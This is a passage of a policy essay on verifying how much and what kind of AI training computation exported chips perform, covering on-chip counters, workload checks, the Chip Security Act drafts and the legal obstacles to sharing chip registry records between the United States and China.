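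The parties could then count any missing time as if the chips had run at their peak rate. If 1 percent of the 90 days were missing for all 10,000 chips, this would add 7.8 × 10²³ operations, or about 2.5 percent of the run, which an honest operator could tolerate. Deleting entries to hide work would not lower an operator's total, because at least as many operations would be added as were hidden.

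Measuring operations could improve the remote-access rule too, because TPP measures speed, not how long a customer uses the chips. At 40 percent utilization, a Chinese company renting 750 H100s for a year could do about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations while staying under the threshold. A company renting 10,000 H100s for one day would exceed the threshold but do only about 3.5 × 10²³ operations. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up capacity.

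### Grouping chips into one run

The 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations in the example could be one large training run or ten smaller ones of 3.1 × 10²⁴ each. If an agreement limited each run to 10²⁵ operations, only the single large run would break it, but the counters would show the same total in both cases.

Chips training one model together exchange results constantly, whereas chips on separate jobs have little need to communicate. Link identity would let each chip sign a record of which devices it exchanged data with, and how much. A verifier could use those records to map the site and see which chips had worked as a group. The amount matters because a data center's network may connect every machine in the building, whether or not they share a job.

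The remote-access rule raises the same problem. BIS adds together the capacity of "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work as a unified whole. A Chinese company with 700 H100s in each of two Malaysian data centers would have about 11 million TPP at each, just under the threshold, but 22 million if the two were linked. Location checks would confirm that the chips were at separate sites, which might make the arrangement look less suspicious.

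An operator could get around link records by training a model on one group of chips, saving it, and continuing a month later on another group that had never communicated with the first. To connect the two groups, inspectors would need evidence that the second had started from the saved model, so they would have to examine the work the chips did.

### Checking the kind of work

Workload verification could use samples of a chip's memory. A possible procedure is:

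1. At random moments, the chip makes a digital fingerprint of part of its memory, then signs it and records the time.
2. The operator keeps saved copies of the model, along with the training data and code.
3. Inspectors choose some of the fingerprints after the run is over.
4. A trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both governments have secured, repeats the declared work leading up to each chosen moment.
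5. The cluster compares its own memory with the fingerprint and reports only whether they match.

The chip would need little extra memory, since storing one 48-byte fingerprint a day for five years would take less than 90 kilobytes. The operator would need much more storage. A model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers it learns) takes up about 2 terabytes at 2 bytes per parameter, so daily copies over 90 days would fill at least 180 terabytes.

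Inspectors would need to check very few samples to find a large violation. Suppose the operator secretly used 1,000 of the 10,000 chips for 30 of the 90 days to train another model. With one sample from each chip each day, about 3.3 percent of the samples would come from the secret work. Inspectors who checked 100 samples at random would have a 97 percent chance of picking at least one from the secret work. A trusted cluster of 1,000 similar chips could repeat even 1 percent of the whole run in nine days.

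These figures depend on inspectors recognizing secret work when they see it. Chips can produce slightly different results from the same calculation if they add numbers in a different order, so a rerun may not match the original exactly unless the software controls for this. A cheat might also write code and data that pass a partial rerun while hiding other work. Baker and colleagues list tests for such code among the unsolved research problems.

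Baker and colleagues also examine how to account for repeated operations. Training software often does the same calculation twice to avoid storing the result. An operator could declare a job that needed 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations and attribute the other 10²⁵ recorded by the counters to repeated calculations, when they had gone into a second model. To challenge this, inspectors would need their own estimate of how efficiently the declared job should run, which Baker and colleagues consider another open problem.

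### How the Act lost workload verification

The Chip Security Act originally provided for this research, but only by ordering a study. S. 1705, the Senate bill of May 2025, told Commerce to assess what might be added to location checks and to examine the "feasibility, reliability, and effectiveness" of several things, including "workload verification methods".

The July 2025 draft deleted the phrase after about two months, along with the instruction to study ways of modifying illicitly acquired chips. It also narrowed one of the assessment's aims from preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips to detecting diversion.

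| Version | Workload verification | Record of chips and end users |
|---|---|---|
| S. 1705, May 2025 | Commerce must study it | Commerce may keep one, using information from license holders |
| July 2025 draft | Deleted | The same |
| August 2025 draft | Absent | The same, but with the contents still unsettled |
| June 2026 amendment | Absent | Commerce may keep one, using information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, securing or distributing exported chips |

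The drafts do not explain why workload verification was removed. Industry's best-known objection came eight months later, in March 2026, when the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible." That objection would be stronger against workload verification than against location checks, since nobody has shown that workload verification works on a large cluster. Representative Foster's account of Nvidia's private confidence doesn't answer the objection as applied to workload verification, because Foster was describing chip tracking, which doesn't measure computation.

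Doubts about feasibility are a reason to do a study. Congress could restore one by adding a line that asks Commerce to examine "methods for measuring the amount, and confirming the kind, of computation that a covered product performs".

Even without that line, the June 2026 amendment leaves some room to go beyond location checks. Commerce would have to examine "any other method" it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorized use or access. Its initial assessment would also cover ways to tell whether a chip has been "illegally diverted or accessed", which could reasonably include remote access.

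The November rule makes this room for later enhancements more useful. One permitted purpose of the enhancements is better compliance with export law, which now depends on how much computing power a Chinese customer gets and what the customer does with it. An official could therefore justify protected counters as a way to enforce an existing American rule, without mentioning a future agreement. The Act's main requirement would still cover only diversion.

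Every version has included the chip registry, but only as an option. The drafters seem to have been unsure about it, since the August 2025 draft contains a bracketed question about what the record is. The June 2026 amendment is clearer about who must supply information, and it would also support research into tracing products through their life cycle.

Rehman is right that the record should be compulsory. Commerce can add a field to a database at any time, but it can't easily reconstruct who bought a used server in 2028 from a reseller that closed in 2029. If Commerce doesn't want to hold a complete list of the world's exported chips, which would be an attractive target for spies, it could require sellers and operators to keep their own records in a common format. It could then collect only what an investigation needed.

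### Reserving the functions now

Hardware features take years to reach most of the chips in use, so waiting for an agreement before asking for counters could leave the parties without them for much of the agreement's first decade. The counters, clock and link records are also small additions to an AI chip, and BIS could still use them to enforce the remote-access rule if no agreement came.

Chip companies might also benefit. Baker and colleagues argue that if the United States could verify how buyers used exported chips, it might not need to ban sales to whole countries, and companies could earn more. This is plausible for countries such as Malaysia, but verification is less likely to persuade US officials to allow sales of the best American chips to China, because they also worry about China's military and about strengthening a competitor.

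The argument against adding compute accounting is that it would turn a location mandate into surveillance. Supporters have reassured buyers that a ping can't read what a chip is computing. If the next generation of chips had hardware to report that, buyers could fairly say the reassurance had been temporary. Chinese officials, who already suspected a backdoor in the H20, would have a documented feature to point to. Even a counter's totals could reveal when a company was training a model, and detailed counters can leak information between customers who share a chip.

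The development of the rules gives this fear some basis. In 2014 BIS still treated rented computing power as outside its authority, but by 2026 it was regulating who could rent that power and for what. Baker and colleagues, who favor verification, warn that without enough restraint it could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power.

The objection is much stronger against memory sampling, which accesses a customer's model and data, than against a counter, which produces a number. Commerce should ask designers for counters, secure time and link identity now, and wait to ask for memory sampling until governments have agreed on who may use it and how. Meanwhile, designers could reserve space for the fingerprints without giving anyone access to a customer's work.

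Commerce could also separate the two systems in practice:

- The location report should contain no readings from the counters.
- The chip should release its usage log only with the owner's signature as well as a verifier's request.
- Routine reports should give a total for a site over a week or more, without hourly figures for each chip.
- Any duty to hand over usage logs should need its own rule, with its own public comment period.

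The owner's signature is the most important of these safeguards because it would be built into the chip, so a later administration couldn't remove it by changing a regulation. If an owner refused to sign, the other side could, under an agreement, count the owner's chips as running at their peak rate. That would still give the parties an upper bound on compute use, and it would give the owner a reason to cooperate.

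Chipmakers should announce the functions. If a Chinese laboratory found an undocumented counter in an American chip, Beijing would be unlikely to believe it was meant to help both sides keep an agreement.

### Measuring from outside the chip

The parties could also measure computation with equipment outside the chip. This would avoid adding functions to products sold to ordinary customers, and it would work for chips already in use and for those China designs itself. Baker and colleagues describe two main types of such equipment.

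Network taps copy the data passing between chips. Both governments would examine the taps before installing them, and a trusted cluster would analyze the data without releasing it. The data could show directly which chips were working together. If researchers can work out how to do the analysis, the data could also show whether a cluster ran only the work its operator had declared. The strongest versions of the taps would need redesigned hardware next to the chip.

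Analog sensors measure physical signs of activity, such as power use. Suppose each of the 10,000 chips draws 100 watts when idle and 700 watts at full load. The site's chips would use between 1 and 7 megawatts in total. A steady reading of 1 megawatt would be good evidence that they weren't training anything. A reading of 4 megawatts would be harder to interpret, because moving data to and from memory also uses power but adds few operations. If inspectors could estimate total operations only to within 10 percent, the margin of error on a run of 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations would be 3.1 × 10²⁴, enough to hide a smaller run.

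For this reason, Baker and colleagues combine the sensors with reruns. A trusted cluster would rerun samples of the declared work to confirm that they were genuine. The sensors would test whether the declared work accounted for all the power the site had used, so an operator hiding a second model would have to explain the extra electricity.

Compute accounting would still be possible if the first mandate left out counters, but the parties would have to build sensors, install them at every large site and let each other's technicians inspect them. The figures would probably also be less precise. According to Baker and colleagues, on-chip features could eventually have the smallest margins of error.

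The first mandate could make that work easier at almost no cost. Commerce could require operators of large sites abroad to keep network diagrams, electricity records and a list of which customer used which chips. These records would also help BIS enforce the remote-access rule. Commerce should also avoid approving any chip security feature that stops an owner from attaching outside monitoring equipment.

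## Making chip data lawful to share with other governments

Even if the Commerce Department kept excellent records of exported chips, American officials might have no clear legal right to share them with Beijing. Chinese officials would face similar limits on what they could share with Washington. Each government can change its laws, but companies also make promises to customers when they sell or rent out chips, and those promises are harder to change afterward.

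In a hypothetical chip registry entry from June 2029, chip 4417 is in a data center in Johor, Malaysia. An American cloud company owns it and rents it to a German drugmaker, whose contact person is an engineer in Frankfurt. In this scenario, the United States and China have agreed to limit training runs, including those on chips their companies own abroad. The Chinese government wants to confirm that the chip is at a declared site and that the drugmaker is its user.

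Different laws apply each time someone passes the record on.

| Step | Main legal question |
|---|---|
| The cloud company gives the record to BIS | Do its contract with the drugmaker or European law limit what it can reveal? |
| BIS gives it to another US agency | Does that agency enforce export controls? |
| BIS gives it to Beijing | Does any law authorize the disclosure, and is the record classified? |
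| An American engineer explains the location check to Beijing | Does the explanation include controlled technology? |

### What US law allows BIS to share

BIS should be careful about where it gets each detail it plans to share. Exporters name the buyer in an electronic filing when they ship a chip, and those filings have their own confidentiality rule. Officials who disclose them without authority risk civil penalties, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. If BIS copied the buyer's name from the filing, it might have to satisfy two sets of rules before sharing it. Asking the company directly would avoid this, and BIS can already demand records from anyone subject to export control law and subpoena people who refuse.

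The main rule for BIS's own records is section 4820(h) of title 50 of the U.S. Code (*Enforcement*), which comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It requires Commerce to withhold from "public disclosure" the information it obtains through license applications, reporting requirements, investigations and other export control work. This information is also exempt from Freedom of Information Act requests. The only exception to the ban on public disclosure is for information whose release the Secretary of Commerce determines to be "in the national interest", and the provision sets no criteria for that decision.

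Sharing inside the US government is much easier. Officials must pass relevant information to other agencies that enforce export controls, unless this would endanger intelligence or law enforcement sources and methods. They may also share it case by case with agencies that have no enforcement role.

Section 4820(h) never mentions foreign governments, so whether it forbids giving Beijing the record for chip 4417 depends largely on the word "public". Sharing the record in confidence is arguably not public disclosure, in which case the section wouldn't forbid it. The section also protects information "obtained or furnished" under international agreements, which suggests that Congress expected some exchange with other countries. But Congress described sharing among federal agencies in detail and gave no similar instructions for sharing abroad. A cautious government lawyer could conclude that the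 section neither prohibits the disclosure nor authorizes it.

That gap matters because of a second law, the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose certain business information "to any extent not authorized by law". The penalty is up to a year in prison and the loss of their job. The Act protects information about a company's operations, which would probably include where a cloud company keeps its chips and who rents them. Unlike section 4820(h), it covers private disclosure as well as public, so an official would need legal authority even to give Beijing the record in confidence.

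Commerce probably couldn't solve this just by writing a regulation. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a regulation can authorize disclosure under the Trade Secrets Act only if Congress gave the agency power to issue it. The Secretary could point to the national-interest exception, but it appears in a rule about public release, so its use for a confidential transfer to a rival would be open to dispute. A later Secretary could also decline to make the same determination and cut off the evidence, so Beijing would have little reason to rely on it.

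Classification could add another obstacle. President Obama's 2009 executive order on classified information lets officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something sensitive. One chip's record might be unclassified while the whole registry was classified, because the registry would show where American companies' foreign computing power is concentrated. Officials could still share it with foreign governments, but they would need separate approval.

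### Explaining how the check works

The record contains no chip technology, but Beijing would also want to know how the chip signed its reply and how BIS calculated the location. US export rules control the technology for designing or making advanced chips separately from the chips themselves, and they generally count showing that technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export. Showing a Chinese specialist a confidential root-of-trust design in Virginia could therefore require a US license, even if the specialist took no documents home.

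Published technology is generally outside these rules, though some encryption code has extra conditions. If a manufacturer has published the format of a chip's reply and the design of its root of trust, an engineer can explain them to Chinese officials without a license for each conversation. If the manufacturer has shown the design only to chosen reviewers, the US government would need to issue a license or create an exception for inspections under the agreement. It should do this before the inspectors arrive, because a licensing delay could look like an attempt to hide something.

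### What the Chip Security Act would change

The May 2025 bill, the July 2025 draft and the June 2026 amendment neither authorize Commerce to give registry records to another government nor forbid it. Officials should not treat this silence as permission, because the Trade Secrets Act would still apply.

The versions differ on confidentiality. S. 1705, the original Senate bill, directed Commerce to "prioritize confidentiality" only when implementing mechanisms beyond the first location check. The July 2025 congressional draft kept that limit and added cybersecurity. The June 2026 amendment applies the confidentiality rule in section 4820(h) to the whole chip security section, including the registry. This would help companies by making clear which rule protects their records, but it would also carry the uncertainty about sharing data with foreign governments into the new law.

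The amendment also applies a provision that exempts Commerce's export work from the usual court review of agency decisions. If Commerce decided to send chip 4417's record to Beijing, the cloud company might struggle to get a judge to stop it. Any law that permits sharing should therefore give companies notice and a short period to object.

One clause in the U.S. Congress text of June 2026 requires Commerce, when it proposes its rule, to explain how the requirements would work in countries with data privacy laws or data localization laws, which can require companies to store information within the country. Commerce must also offer flexibility where those laws call for a different approach. It could use that flexibility to accept evidence that stays with a chip's owner, for reasons unrelated to a future treaty.

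The amendment does not apply the Act's requirements to chips in Virginia, so Commerce might have no record of their location to share. Congress would need to authorize both collecting and sharing that information before Beijing could use it to check American data centers.

### Why strict confidentiality is useful

Companies are more candid when they know the government won't share what they tell it. A server manufacturer that suspects one of its distributors of sending chips to Shenzhen might wait for firmer evidence or say nothing if its report could reach competitors or Chinese buyers. Customer lists and delivery dates are also valuable to competitors.

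Disclosure can ruin an investigation too. If BIS told the Chinese government that it had traced a diverted chip to a particular warehouse, the smugglers might hear about it and move the other chips, or work out who had informed on them. The government may itself be the buyer in some cases, so its promise to keep the information secret would not remove this risk.

These are strong reasons to keep tips and investigation files confidential. They are weaker for a chip's automatic reply, because the chip responds to a location check the same way no matter who later sees the result. Owners might still resist enrolling their chips, but that is a separate problem from employees being less frank. Section 4820(h) puts both kinds of information under the same rule. A sharing law could separate them by allowing only a few fields to be shared, such as the chip's identity, its site, the date and the registered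 user.

Officials should share the same fields for every chip, including those under investigation, and keep their suspicions in a separate file. If they withheld records only for chips under investigation, and Beijing received 9,999 of an operator's 10,000 records, it would know which chip interested BIS.

### Laws and contracts on the other side

Chinese companies would need permission to send equivalent records to Washington. Article 36 of China's 2021 Data Security Law bars organizations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval from Chinese authorities. Fines for a serious breach can reach 5 million yuan. BIS is a law enforcement body, so an operator in Guizhou could break Chinese law by sending its chip records to a BIS server. Sending them to an American company's server might avoid Article 36. But China also requires a government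 security assessment before companies export what it calls "important data", and regulators could decide that this includes chip locations.

State-secrets law would be a greater obstacle for chips in military or government laboratories. The Chinese government decides what counts as a state secret, and a revision that took effect in May 2024 also requires official bodies to protect "work secrets", less sensitive information that could still do harm if leaked. A Chinese agency could cite either category to refuse to show where its chips are.

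Governments could overcome these obstacles by agreement more easily than private companies could on their own. Article 36 directs Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests for data according to treaties and agreements China has joined, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. Beijing could therefore approve an entire category of chip records in advance. The parties should also agree that secrecy law does not excuse a missing record. If either government refused to approve the transfer of a record for a declared chip, the other could treat the chip as having failed to respond and ask for an inspection.

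Beijing would also worry about what happened to Chinese records in Washington. Under section 4820(h), the chair or senior minority member of a responsible congressional committee can request any information Commerce has obtained under export control law. The committee can disclose confidential information if its full membership decides that withholding it would harm the national interest, so Chinese records held by BIS could become public after a committee vote. Congress is unlikely to give up this power, but the two governments could reduce the risk by letting American verifiers examine Chinese records at a joint facility and keep only their conclusions.

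European law also matters because the drugmaker is German. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people, so it would protect the engineer's name but not normally a chip's location or a large company's name. Under Article 48, a foreign government's order to transfer personal data is generally enforceable in Europe only if it rests on an international agreement, though a company may have another legal ground for the transfer. The simplest solution is to leave the engineer out of the record, since Beijing doesn't need the name to verify the chip.

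Some rules also protect non-personal data. The European Union's Data Act requires cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from accessing such data held in the EU if this would conflict with EU law or a member state's law. If the cloud company kept its customer records in Frankfurt, it might have to resist a request that would be routine for records in Johor.

Finally, the cloud company has a contract with the drugmaker, and cloud contracts commonly promise to keep a customer's information confidential unless the law compels disclosure. A nonbinding request from a foreign ministry would not meet that condition. A US law that only allowed companies to cooperate might not either, so the company would need a legal duty to disclose or the drugmaker's consent.

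### Four ways to make sharing lawful

Congress could expressly authorize officials to share chip records, stating which records they may share, with whom and for what purpose. For other sensitive information, section 4588 of title 50 of the U.S. Code already lets the responsible Secretary disclose protected information to the government of an American "ally or partner" when national security requires it. The same wording in a chip law would allow BIS to share chip 4417's record with Japan, but not with China. For mutual verification, the authority should depend on whether an agreement is in force, whatever the two countries' other relations.

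The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer model because its members include both the United States and China. American companies must report on certain chemicals, and the U.S. Code's *Confidentiality of information* section for that treaty exempts some of the information from Freedom of Information Act requests. The section also makes a specific exception so that the Technical Secretariat, the international body that inspects chemical plants, can still receive the information.

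Companies' confidential information can stay protected even when the government uses it in legal proceedings. Under the chemical treaty rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, hearings are closed unless the judge finds good reason to open them, and companies can ask the judge to restrict access to their confidential information. BIS administers these rules, so it already has experience protecting company secrets under an international verification system.

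A clause for chip records could read: "The Secretary shall provide a location or end-user record to another government, or to an international body, where an agreement in force for the United States requires it and the recipient must keep the record confidential. Such disclosure is authorized by law for the purposes of section 1905 of title 18." Section 1905 is the Trade Secrets Act. The clause uses "shall" because "may" would let an official stop sharing without breaking American law. Congress could still repeal the clause, but it would have to do so openly.

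With this clause, BIS could send Beijing the full record for chip 4417. The clause would remove the main obstacle in American law but would not override European law. The cloud company might also be in breach of its contract, unless Congress required companies to supply the record for this purpose as well.

As a license condition, Commerce could require everyone who takes control of an exported chip to consent in advance to sharing the chip's record under a future agreement. Section 4588 is also a model here, since it allows officials to disclose information when the parties have agreed. If the cloud company and the drugmaker had both consented, the contract would no longer be an obstacle, and neither could easily complain that BIS had revealed its secrets.

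Every company that buys or rents the chip would have to consent. Chip 4417 may have passed from the designer to a server manufacturer, a distributor and the cloud company before the drugmaker rented it. If the distributor left the clause out of its contract, BIS would have consent from only some of the companies. Commerce could reduce this risk by requiring each seller to obtain the next buyer's signature, and each cloud company to include the clause in its rental terms.

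Consent also has legal limits. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, so the engineer in Frankfurt could not validly consent merely because the employer's supplier demanded it. Consent would not exempt a Chinese company from the Data Security Law. The clause would also not cover chips in Virginia, which need no export license, and it would be hard to get owners to accept it for chips that BIS had already approved for sale.

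Some buyers would refuse if they thought Washington might one day give their details to Beijing. An Indian defense contractor, for instance, would have good reason to object. The clause should therefore apply only if an agreement covers the buyer's chips, limit the record to the agreed fields, and require notice before the first transfer.

Commerce could give chip owners a copy of each signed reply and the right to show it to any verifier. The cloud company could then send evidence about chip 4417 straight to Beijing. Neither Section 4820(h), which controls what the US government does with its records, nor the Trade Secrets Act, which applies to federal employees, would stop the company from showing its own copy. The copy would also be harder to classify, since classification generally applies to information that the government owns or controls.

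Proving a chip's location requires both the chip's signature and a signed statement from the landmark server that states the server's position and the response time. The server must give that statement to the owner. If it sends its measurements only to BIS or the chip's manufacturer, the owner will have nothing useful to show Beijing.

Even with both signatures, the evidence would not show who was renting the chip. The cloud company could supply a copy of the rental contract with the price and the engineer's name removed, but it would first need the drugmaker's permission. Beijing would then have to either trust the contract or ask the drugmaker to confirm it.

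The owner could also hide unfavorable evidence. If it had moved 500 chips to an undeclared site, it could show Beijing only the replies from the chips that remained. An agreement would need to require each government to make its own companies produce the evidence for every declared chip. Evidence from chips in China would still need Beijing's approval under the Data Security Law, which the agreement could provide.

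**BIS could share only verdicts or totals.** It could tell Beijing that chip 4417 had passed, or include the chip in a count of chips at declared sites. The count could come with one of the proofs that conceal individual chips. Either report would reveal much less about the cloud company and would not need to mention the drugmaker.

Sharing less detailed data can still be unlawful. The Trade Secrets Act also covers a company's confidential statistics, which a total can reveal when few companies contribute to it. If only two companies had chips in Johor and the total were 40,000, the company with 25,000 would know that its competitor had 15,000. Congress could authorize sharing totals that combine at least five operators, as long as no single operator had most of the chips.

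Arms export rules already treat quantities differently from the rest of a license file. The eCFR's *Disclosure of information* rule requires officials to withhold license information from the public, but has a separate provision for the countries, types and quantities involved. Under the arms export law, those details are normally public unless the President decides that releasing them would harm the national interest. A similar rule for chips could let BIS publish country totals while protecting individual buyers.

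Since Beijing can't recheck a bare verdict, verdicts are suitable for routine reports only if it can demand the evidence behind some of them.

| Solution | What Beijing receives about chip 4417 | What it solves | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express authority | Its site, owner and tenant | The gap in US confidentiality law | European law and possibly the rental contract |
| Consent | The same, if every company has signed | Contracts and most objections from companies | Missing signatures, chips in Virginia and Chinese law |
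| Owner-held evidence | Signed proof of location and an edited rental contract | The limits on what US officials may disclose | Owners who withhold evidence, and Chinese law |
| Verdict or total | A pass, or one chip in a larger count | Most worries about trade secrets | Beijing's inability to repeat the check |

### What to put in the first rule

Letting chip owners keep signed copies of the evidence is the best place to start because it requires no decision about China. Owners could also use the copies to challenge a mistaken accusation by BIS or to satisfy an insurer. Commerce could require the copies in its first proposed rule. That rule should also bar manufacturers from using software licenses to stop owners from sharing their evidence with a verifier under an agreement.

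Commerce should begin collecting consent at the same time, because every month of delay would add more chips sold without it. At first, the consent could cover only sharing with allied governments and bodies created by agreements the United States joins. A trial with Japan would test whether sellers passed the consent clause on to buyers and whether the agreed fields were enough for another government to identify a chip.

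Congress can wait to grant express authority to share chip data with other governments, because doing so later wouldn't require changing any chip or contract. The annual defense bill would give lawmakers a regular opportunity to add it. Even the compulsory registry that Rehman wants would need this authority before BIS could safely show individual records to a rival government.

Until then, the greatest risk is that Commerce, to reassure foreign buyers, will promise never to share their records with any other government. Companies would repeat that promise in their contracts, and breaking it years later would anger customers and invite lawsuits. Commerce could instead promise to keep the records from the public and competitors, and to share them with another government only as US law and an agreement allow.
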